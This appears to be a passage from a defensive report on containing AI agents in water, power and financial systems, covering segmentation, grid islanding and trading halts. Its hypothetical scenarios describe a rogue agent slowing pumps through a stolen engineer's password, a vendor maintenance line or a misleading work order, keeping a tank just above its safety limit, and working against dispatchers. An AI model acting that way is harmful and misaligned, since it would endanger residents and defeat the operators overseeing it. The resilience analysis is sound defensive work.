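Segmentation does not limit what the agent can do within the office network. The agent can still cancel orders, read email and write misleading reports, as far as its permissions allow.

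When an AI on an office computer tries to send a command to a pump controller, the firewall blocks the message because office computers are not allowed to send anything to controllers. If sensor data leaves the plant over a one-way link, the command cannot enter through that link.

The agent then finds a control engineer's password in an old email. It can use the password to log in to the plant's network as the engineer if the two networks share a directory of users, but not if the plant has its own accounts.

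The pump manufacturer's remote-maintenance line could bypass all of these barriers. It runs from the manufacturer's network straight into the plant, and the agent exchanges messages with the manufacturer every day about parts. The utility can reduce this risk by switching the line on only for individual jobs.

If the agent does reach the controllers and slow the pumps, a separate safety system can still start a pump when the tank runs low. However, that system enforces only the limits engineers built into it, so the agent could keep the tank just above the limit for weeks, leaving the town without enough water to fight a large fire.

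The agent may not need a network link. It could write a work order telling a technician to lower the pump speed and giving a plausible reason. The technician is allowed to change the speed, so a firewall would not block it. To prevent the change, someone has to know how fast the pump should run and question the order.

### Cutting the links

Once staff realise what the agent is doing, they will want to disconnect the plant from the office. *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency (the Australian Signals Directorate), CISA and others, distinguishes separation from isolation. A plant is physically separate if its network shares no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. It can isolate itself if it can disconnect and carry on working.

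Physical isolation requires separate networks, and separation is easy to get wrong. The plant may depend on the office for its user accounts, clock, backups or security certificates. Staff might discover this only after they cut the link and cannot log in to the controls. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only a few can miss dependencies. It also tells operators to keep a paper copy of the plan.

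The guidance suggests cutting links in stages, with a trigger for each stage fixed in advance. Its example is an invented electricity company. A water utility that cut its links in the same order might lose the following:

| Stage | Link cut | What the utility loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff logging in to the plant from home | Engineers have to drive in at night |
| 2 | Staff logging in from elsewhere on the premises | Planners have to telephone the control room |
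| 3 | Everything else between office and plant | Live data for billing, purchasing and the AI agent |
| 4 | Less important links to other operators' control systems | Automatic readings from neighbouring reservoirs |
| 5 | All remaining outside links | Remote control of any pumping station that relies on a telephone company's network |

The last stage is the hardest for a utility whose sites are spread across a county. The guidance says that full isolation may be impossible where sites depend on a telephone company's lines. It advises such operators to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything they send over them.

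Running remote sites by hand takes a lot of people. If the utility has 12 pumping stations, and each needs a 40-minute visit every four hours, staff have to make 72 visits a day. That is 48 hours of work, or six eight-hour shifts, not counting work at the treatment plant. Three months of this would take about 540 shifts. The utility would also need chemicals, fuel and spare parts, and in a widespread emergency other operators would be trying to buy the same supplies.

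Australia's official target is for operators to be able to run in isolation for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. In the United States, CISA asks operators to plan for isolated operation lasting "weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Few operators seem close to this. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) describes a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Some of the others could presumably keep up a reduced service, and an isolated plant may not need manual operation if its own controllers still work. But if the controllers fail, the survey suggests that most operators could keep up full service for two days at most.

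### Experience with real attacks

Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel pipeline from 7 to 12 May 2021 after criminals encrypted files in its business systems. The pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. US agencies said at the time that they had no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls.

Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, told the Senate that the company had stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the controls, which would mean it did not trust the barriers between its networks. CNN, citing three people briefed on the matter, reported that the company stopped it because the billing system was compromised and it was afraid it would not know how much to charge. If so, the barriers held, but the fuel still stopped because the company could not sell it without its office computers.

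Colonial ran one line between North Carolina and Maryland by hand while local fuel stocks lasted. In 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fines of nearly $1 million and said the company's poor planning for a manual restart had contributed to the disruption.

An attack on more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026 did much less harm. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, two water towers had equipment linked to the mobile phone network. Staff disconnected it, and the problem went no further, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Strike Minnesota Water Utilities, One Plant Briefly Offline*. But in Braham, a town of about 1,700, the attackers shut down the well and treatment plant, leaving only the water in the tower, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*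 (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers took manual control of the pump and had the water flowing again within a couple of hours.

The attackers seem to have chosen devices that were open to the internet, some of them still using the manufacturer's default password. The Minnesota case is therefore better evidence for manual fallback than for segmentation, which the affected equipment largely lacked. The towns also had time to respond, because a water tower can supply customers for hours while staff work out what is wrong. Utilities elsewhere fared worse that summer. Alec Davison, an analyst at the water industry's security network, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that attackers had locked operators out by changing passwords, which led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities into "sustained manual operations".

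Few good measurements exist of how much segmentation limits a breach. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, more than one in five industrial organisations had suffered a cyber incident in the past year, and 40% of the incidents disrupted operations. Organisations that had used threat intelligence to improve their segmentation, monitoring and detection reported significantly better results. This is weak evidence that segmentation helps, because the organisations were describing their own performance, the survey does not separate segmentation from the other two improvements, and firms that do all three are probably better run.

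Even a complete air gap can fail. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no connection to the internet.

### What agents change

The imagined maintenance agent is useful because it can combine sensor readings from the plant with stock lists and prices from the office, but segmentation is meant to keep those systems apart. CISA and its partners suggest a compromise in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. This works well as long as the agent only gives advice. If managers want it to adjust the pumps itself, someone has to open a path into the plant's network, and closing that path later means giving up the savings from automatic adjustment.

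The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a human in the loop. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models are unreliable and sometimes invent facts. Operators may therefore feel free to drop the rule as models improve. But an AI might also work against human control, which is a reason to keep the rule even for a model that never makes mistakes.

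Suppliers also create connections across these barriers. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies suggest asking whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and insisting on a way to turn off its AI features. Outside access was already a weak point before such products became common. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports that half of the industrial incidents in SANS's survey began with unauthorised access from outside, often through a contractor's remote-maintenance link. Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access.

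A one-way link, such as a data diode, stops an AI agent's commands, but an operator can still read the agent's recommendation and type it into the controls. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear themselves. But operators whose manual skills have faded, a risk the agencies also mention, would be worse at both checking the AI and taking over from it.

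Agents also move faster than people can respond. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory, they got from the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). They met every objective in all eight scenarios. Booz Allen sells security services, and results in a working plant may differ. But even if the agents took ten times as long in a real network, they would reach the control network in under three hours. In SANS's survey, organisations detected only about half of incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48.

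The older defences are still useful. CISA (2026) reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* that attackers who use AI agents rely on the same techniques and weaknesses as before, but at greater speed and scale. A properly configured one-way link blocks commands however fast they arrive. Speed does weaken defences that depend on a person deciding to disconnect the network. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security firm Xage, told SecurityWeek that threats often move through trusted connections and stolen credentials "long before a crisis response begins".

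Staff also have to notice that something is wrong. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see. At the water utility, a work order to slow a pump looks like any other work order. In October 2026, three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents, from preparation to recovery, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

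### When separation works

Separating networks works best against an agent that spreads through network links, and the barriers have to be in place before the agent misbehaves. Rehearsal matters nearly as much, because managers who doubt that a plant can run without its network connections will hesitate to disconnect it. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends practising manual operation and routinely testing backups and standby systems. The best first step for a small utility with little money may be to run the plant by hand for one day each season. This keeps up manual skills and shows which office systems the plant depends on without staff realising it.

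Separating networks does not protect against a fault in an AI model that every zone uses. The office agent, the control-room adviser and the software that detects unusual readings could all use one supplier's model. A single fault could then disable all three at the same time (a common-cause failure), leaving operators without warnings when they needed them. At least one layer of protection should therefore work without AI. For example, a tank could have a float switch and an operator who knows what to do when it trips.

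## Splitting a power grid into islands

Dividing a power grid is harder than dividing a computer network. An office and a water plant can both keep working after someone unplugs the data cable between them, but a region that separates from the rest of its grid, which engineers call an island, must immediately generate as much electricity as it uses. It keeps its power only if it has enough working power stations and controls of its own at the moment it disconnects.

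### Frequency

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must generate it as people use it. If they generate too little, the grid draws the missing energy from their spinning turbines and generators, which slow down. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, at a speed that gives an alternating current of 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Engineers anywhere on the grid can therefore tell whether supply matches demand by measuring the frequency, which falls when supply is too low and rises when it is too high.

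How fast it falls depends on how much energy the spinning machines hold. Engineers express this as the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated power from their motion alone. If their combined rating is S, they hold energy H × S. That energy varies with the square of the frequency, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. Setting the rate of release equal to the power deficit gives the initial rate of fall, where f₀ is the normal frequency:

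df/dt = f₀ × (power deficit / system rating) / (2H)

If a European region with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds suddenly loses imports equal to 10% of its rating, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.625 Hz per second. Unless something slows the fall, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds, which is too little time for a dispatcher to read an alarm, decide what to do and act. Wind and solar farms connect through electronics that usually add no inertia, so a region that relies on them may have a lower H. With an H of 2 seconds, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

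### Automatic defences

Automatic equipment therefore has to respond first. The frequencies below applied in continental Europe in 2006, according to *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, an inquiry by UCTE, the grid operators' association at the time.

1. **Reserves.** Power stations running below full output raise it within seconds as frequency falls.
2. **Load shedding.** Relays disconnect users in blocks. Pumped-storage plants, which use electricity to pump water uphill, stopped pumping at 49.5 Hz. Relays started to cut off ordinary customers near 49 Hz, and cut off more at each further drop of 0.4 or 0.5 Hz.
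3. **Protective disconnection.** Overloaded lines switch off before they suffer damage. Large power stations had to stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz, but could disconnect outside that range to save their turbines.
4. **Islanding.** If enough lines open, part of the grid separates and tries to balance itself.
5. **Black start.** After a total collapse, a few power stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, each supply a small area. Engineers then join these areas together. People direct most of this work, and it takes hours.

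Disconnecting an overloaded line protects equipment, but it can make the wider problem worse because the line's current moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

Islands can be planned or accidental. Before separating a planned island, operators adjust its power stations until almost no power flows across the border, so that disconnecting the lines has little effect on either side. The border of an accidental island depends on which lines fail, so the island may have far more or far less generation than it needs.

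### Three separations in Europe

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage double line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. The shipyard had asked to bring the passage forward by three hours, and E.ON Netz told neighbouring operators about the change only that evening. Its staff judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid could still withstand one more failure.

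A heavily loaded line between E.ON Netz and its neighbour RWE was set to switch off at 3,000 amperes at one end and 2,100 at the other, and E.ON Netz's dispatchers had not taken the lower limit into account. At 22:10 they changed the connections in a substation, expecting the current on that line to fall by about 80 amperes. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, the line switched off, and fifteen seconds later the grid had split into three parts.

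| Area | Generation before the split | Imbalance | Frequency | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 182,700 MW | 8,940 MW too little | Fell to about 49 Hz in 8 seconds | Load shedding of about 17,000 MW, nearly all automatic |
| North-east | 62,300 MW | About 10,000 MW too much | Peaked at about 51.4 Hz | Operators ordered power stations to reduce output |
| South-east | 29,100 MW | About 800 MW too little | Fell to about 49.7 Hz | No load shedding |

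More than 15 million households lost power. With an H of 4 seconds, the formula gives a fall to 49 Hz in the western area in just over three seconds. Reserves probably helped slow the fall, but small power stations made the shortage worse. Many of them only had to stay connected down to 49.5 Hz. About 10,900 MW of generation disconnected, which was more than the imports the area had lost.

In the north-east, wind farms that had disconnected reconnected automatically while there was still too much power, according to slides published by EPRG (2024), an energy policy research group at Cambridge. Several attempts to rejoin the areas also failed because each operator could see only part of the grid. The operators succeeded after 38 minutes, and supply was back to normal in under two hours. UCTE did not audit the information it received from the operators, and E.ON Netz and RWE gave different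 accounts of who had known about the lower limit. The electrical measurements are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what each control room knew.

The second split, on 8 January 2021, began at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, according to *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* by ENTSO-E, the current association of European grid operators. Power shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them, and the grid split in two 20 seconds after the first line switched off. Balkan Green Energy News' *Breakdown of Continental Europe synchronous area started in Croatia* puts the shortage in the north-west at about 6,300 MW. Frequency there fell only to 49.74 Hz, the Polish operator PSE reported in *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021).

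Operators rejoined the two areas after 63 minutes, and customers using 233 MW lost supply, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *How BiH, Croatia, Serbia TSOs reconnected two grid regions* (2021). CEENERGYNEWS credits the better outcome partly to lessons from 2006 and the binding European rules that followed. The north-western area's power shortfall was also about 2,600 MW smaller than the western area's in 2006.

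The third case, on 28 April 2025, ended in a total blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes it to several interacting problems, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and the disconnection of power stations in Spain. Voltage rose quickly, which led more power stations to disconnect. Load shedding works poorly against this kind of failure, because voltage tends to rise further when less power flows through the lines.

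Protection systems cut the Iberian peninsula off from France as its grid collapsed. A small area of south-west France had a very brief disruption, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW in a cascade of about 90 seconds, and that restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Some early attempts at a black start failed, Power Peak Digest reports, but eight restarted islands were running in Spain by 15:30, three hours after the collapse. Hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco helped the recovery, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the European energy regulators' agency.

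Separation from a larger grid does not by itself cause a blackout. The Iberian Peninsula was cut off from the rest of Europe for about an hour on 24 July 2021, and only some customers lost power, according to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). In the 2025 blackout, operators had already lost control of the peninsula's voltage when the lines to France disconnected.

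### Data centres that disconnect together

Large data centres can upset this balance from the demand side. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor, left the grid almost simultaneously, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, places the event in the area served by Dominion, in Virginia.

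A lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. This caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal. Many of the data centres counted such dips and typically switched to backup power after three in one minute, staying on it until staff reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected then and did not return for hours.

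Operators managed the event easily. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and they lowered the voltage by switching off some equipment. But a similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the July event, a line in northern Virginia failed and data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss of demand at about 3,800 MW and says that operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

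These reports describe a common-cause failure, in which protection at many sites reacted to the same dip in the same way. They do not attribute any of the events to AI, but AI could add further causes. A company might let an agent move computing jobs between its data centres to wherever electricity is cheapest, and a faulty agent could move them all at once. Several companies' agents could also cause a large swing in demand without any fault, by responding to the same price.

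In Virginia, the large surrounding grid helped absorb the shock. In an islanded region rated at 20,000 MW with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, losing 3,800 MW of demand would make the frequency rise at about 1.4 Hz per second. Isolating a region with many data centres would therefore make it more vulnerable to sudden changes in their demand.

American rules are only now starting to address sudden changes in electricity demand. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert listing seven actions for grid companies. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that demand was dropping and oscillating within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond. NERC says the companies must take these actions, but *NERC Alert Signals Growing Reliability Focus on Data Centers* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the alert creates no new mandatory obligations.

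The binding rules are coming in stages. Six days before the July event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), which gave NERC until 31 December to submit mandatory standards. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the October draft covered sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

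PJM's proposal would require data centres to stay connected during ordinary disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* that Texas regulators approved their own ride-through rules in July. But PJM said in August that NERC's first standards would not set minimum ride-through requirements, and that it expected those requirements in 2027.

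### When AI runs the island

In the hypothetical electricity market where agents schedule the power stations, neighbouring operators could protect themselves by disconnecting the lines at the border. If the region was importing power equal to 10% of its rating, its frequency would then start to fall at the 0.625 Hz per second calculated above. A planned separation would avoid this by first raising output inside the region. But the agents give the power stations their orders, so engineers might have to take over the controls at each station in person.

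The simplest defences would probably work best. A load-shedding relay measures the frequency where it is installed and needs no instructions, so it would still work if the dispatching AI failed, provided that the AI could not change the relay's settings. For the same reason, the AI should not be able to change ride-through settings or limits on how fast a data centre may change its demand.

Separation also works when nobody knows what caused the disturbance. Relays cut Spain and Portugal off from France long before investigators could explain the blackout. However, opening power lines stops only electrical disturbances from spreading. AI agents could still reach neighbouring grids through data links, so operators would also need to have segmented their control networks.

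The comparison with 2006 is weakest on recovery. Each area then had dispatchers who could phone power stations and tell them to change their output. A region that has lost control of its grid AI may have few such people, and the AI is still inside the island. If it works against the dispatchers, islanding protects the neighbours but leaves the region's residents dependent on a hostile control system. Even with experienced staff and help from abroad, Spain took 16 hours to recover.

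The quick reset that Gruetzemacher favours after an accidental loss of control also carries risks. In 2006, wind farms reconnected automatically and made the surplus of power worse, even though no adversary was involved. An operator who can see the whole grid should decide when each part reconnects.

Neighbours can still send electricity for a black start while keeping data connections cut, but that electricity could also run the AI's computers, which is a problem if people are trying to stop the AI by cutting its power. Gruetzemacher also proposes physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure rapidly. To restart the grid, a region would also need crews at its black-start stations who can start them and hold the frequency steady by hand, using controls the AI cannot reach.

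## Trading halts and automatic stops

Stock exchanges also have automatic stops, and they can stop more easily than power grids. A share that nobody can trade for 15 minutes still belongs to its owner, so exchanges can halt trading first and look for the cause afterwards. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers after an accidental loss of control, and the American rule on market halts is one of the models for them.

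### Four layers of protection

American share trading has several stops, from one that closes the whole market to one that blocks a single order.

| Layer | Trigger | Who stops trading | How it restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Exchanges, on an automatic signal | By auction after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20% fall |
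| Price band for one share | For most large shares, the price stays 5% above or below its recent average for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists the share | By auction after five minutes |
| Order check | An order breaks a limit on price, size or the firm's capital | The broker's software | The broker corrects the order or changes the limit |
| Kill switch | A firm's trading looks out of control | Staff at the firm or the exchange, or software with a loss limit | The firm fixes the fault and reconnects |

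Market-wide trading halts are meant for falls so severe that they may exhaust liquidity, the supply of people ready to trade, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A central data processor checks the index every second. Falls of 7% and 13% can each trigger a halt only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 a fund manager used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. According to the official inquiry, as reported in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm aimed each minute to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Posner writes in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* that the $4.1 billion sale took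 20 minutes instead of the usual five hours.

The Dow Jones index fell about 9% at its lowest point. At the time, a market-wide halt required a 10% fall, so share trading continued, and a few shares sold for a penny.

A much smaller stop probably helped more. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, even as the market rose. This fits Gruetzemacher's argument that a runaway interaction ends when something breaks the link between its parts, even if the original cause remains. But we can't know what would have happened without the pause, and it did not prevent a second crisis in individual shares.

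Within weeks, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks. The price bands later replaced those pauses.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order software for 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new orders switched it on again.

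Power Peg had once counted completed trades to determine when to stop. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the program, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The server therefore kept sending orders for trades it had already made. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of other shares, and it lost more than $460 million.

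Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not generally read messages of that type. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at that limit would have ended the trading in about a second.

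Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier errors. In 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, then fixed that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders.

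Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Its loss of control was too mild to meet the narrow definition, because disconnecting the servers would have ended it at once. It was also largely local. The fault did not spread to any other firm's software, although Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

### Two tests of the market-wide halt

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the breaker's first trading day, the market reached the 5% threshold, then hit 7% seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both thresholds again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted 30 minutes (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). The regulator suspended the breaker that day.

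The American breaker had a better test in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and falls:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
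| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The weakest step was stopping futures trading, which CME staff did by hand, about a minute late, after hearing of the halt on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

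The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group was made up of the exchanges and FINRA, which regulates brokers, with advisers from large investment and trading firms, so it was largely judging its own system. The times and prices are reliable, but they do not prove that the halts caused the calm that followed.

### Does a nearby halt speed up selling?

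Trading halts are meant to give people time to find out what is happening and place orders at sensible prices. But investors may sell early to avoid being unable to sell during a halt, pushing the market towards the threshold that triggers one. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen and colleagues use a model of two investors to show how the prospect of a trading halt could push prices down. The more optimistic investor borrows to buy extra shares. If trading stops, he cannot sell when bad news arrives and may be unable to repay the loan. He therefore sells as the price nears the threshold for a halt, and the pessimist buys only at a price low enough to match his own view. That lowers the price further and makes a halt more likely. By the time the market closes, the price depends entirely on the pessimist's view, however little money he has.

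In the final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market moved closer to a threshold, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased. These results fit the model, but days near the threshold are also days of heavy losses, when markets tend to be volatile anyway.

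The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and that the index stopped falling before 13% after each of the four halts. This evidence is weak because the index reached 6% on only five days and went on to 7% on four of them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile just after trading reopened but increased buying of the hardest-hit shares, and concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

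The results from China are less favourable. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2016 halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues deliberately left panic and missing information out of their model, so it measures the harm a halt does but not the harm it might prevent. Both sides could accept that the threshold should depend on how much the market normally moves. China set a 5% threshold in a volatile market and closed the market after a move of only two more percentage points. The first American breaker to trip, in 1997, had the same fault. It halted trading after a 4.5% fall, which the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, and closed the market for the day at about 7%.

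The 1997 thresholds were also set as fixed numbers of points on the Dow, so they represent smaller percentage falls as the index rises. *米国株が急落* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the Dow lost 1,833 points on 5 November 2026. Under the 1997 rule, a fall of 550 points would have closed the market that day, although 550 points is now only about 1% of the index.

A halt in one place can also send trading elsewhere. American market-wide halts cover all the share and options exchanges at once, which leaves fewer other places to trade.

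South Korea's "sidecar" temporarily restricts program trading, in which software sends large batches of orders, while leaving other trading open. By 30 July 2026 the exchange had used it 43 times that year on the main index, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. Share prices often kept falling until an 8% drop triggered the full circuit breaker, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*. Prices might have fallen faster without the sidecar, but this record is a reason not to assume that a short pause in program trading will calm other traders.

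### When the traders are AI agents

Financial regulators worry that firms with similar AI models will trade alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act the same way under stress. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that bring them about. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, highlighted the financial industry's reliance on a few AI suppliers. A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund had advised regulators to consider new circuit breakers for AI-driven trading. These warnings were about what could happen and did not identify any crash that AI had caused.

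*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a market with no attacker, in which a programmed sale lowers prices by 2.6%. Two hundred trading agents running on a DeepSeek model turned this dip into a flash crash in 32% of runs, and 300 did so in 94%. Agents running on Google's Gemini bought part of the dip, but 800 of them still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Agents running on a third model, Luna, did not trade on price changes alone and made crashes no more likely.

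The simulated agents could also deepen a crash that had begun elsewhere. A set of safeguards, including hard limits, stopped both problems. Real markets mix many models and strategies, so the percentages are a poor guide to the actual risk, but the number of agents and the choice of model clearly matter.

AI agents may soon trade many things besides shares. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomasev and colleagues, describes a possible market in which agents trade with one another faster than people can follow. A flash crash in that market could spread to the human economy if the two are openly linked.

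*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also by Tomasev and colleagues, proposes circuit breakers for such a market. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents making new tools unusually fast. The first response might be to raise the cost of transactions or limit how often certain agents can act. The strongest response would pause all non-essential agent activity until somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal gives no thresholds, and the effect of a pause would depend heavily on which activity counts as essential.

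### A worked example

Suppose AI agents order nearly all of a country's medicines. When one wholesaler's stock runs low, several pharmacies' agents order extra in case it runs out. Other agents detect the falling stock and do the same. Within hours the warehouses are empty, although patients are taking no more medicine than usual. The invented figures below show how a circuit breaker for this sector might work.

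Every ten minutes, the breaker compares the number of packs ordered with the usual number for that time of the week. A percentage threshold is better than a fixed number of packs, which would go out of date as the Dow's point thresholds did.

To choose the threshold, assume that the runaway adds 1% to normal orders at first and that this excess doubles every ten minutes. It then reaches a threshold of T% after 10 × log₂(T) minutes. Assume also that ordinary readings are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, and that each false alarm stops the agents for three hours, costing $1 million an hour.

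| Threshold above normal | Time for the runaway to reach it | False alarms | Average cost of false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49 minutes | 71 a year | $213 million |
| 40% | 53 minutes | 1.7 a year | $5 million |
| 50% | 56 minutes | One in 66 years | $45,000 |

The 50% threshold is the best of the three, since waiting seven more minutes removes nearly all the false alarms. In practice there would be more false alarms than this, because a flu outbreak can cause bigger swings than a bell curve allows. Records from before a breaker existed can also make halts look rarer than they will be, because traders change their behaviour when they know a halt is possible, as Chen and colleagues' model suggests.

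The circuit breaker has to cover every wholesaler at once, or agents that one wholesaler turned away would order from another. Pharmacists can still place urgent orders by phone.

During the halt, each pharmacy receives the same delivery as on that day the week before, according to a list that the agents cannot change. This is the sector's safe state, and it also weakens the magnet effect, because an agent that can count on the usual delivery has less reason to rush in an order before the halt.

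Trading halts usually end on a timer, but here an official at the medicines regulator decides when to restart, once staff have found the cause. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems return in a "safe mode" for checks, so the agents could begin by proposing orders without sending them. A tenth of pharmacies would then return to automatic ordering, followed by the rest, with a temporary cap on each order so that the backlog does not trip the breaker again.

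Gruetzemacher also argues that if a breaker fails, the systems it protects should disconnect. Under that rule, losing the order data in this example would halt the agents, so the breaker needs more than one source of that data. The US market's data processor reads three copies of the index feed for the same reason. Wholesalers should also rehearse the halt, as US exchanges do several times a year.

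### Where automatic stops fail

Medicine orders are easy to count, but a government whose agents run its taxes, customs and payments has no single number like the S&P 500 to watch. It could watch several, but ten independent measures with 1.7 false alarms a year each would produce about 17 a year in total. Requiring two measures to trip together would prevent most of these, but it could also delay a necessary halt.

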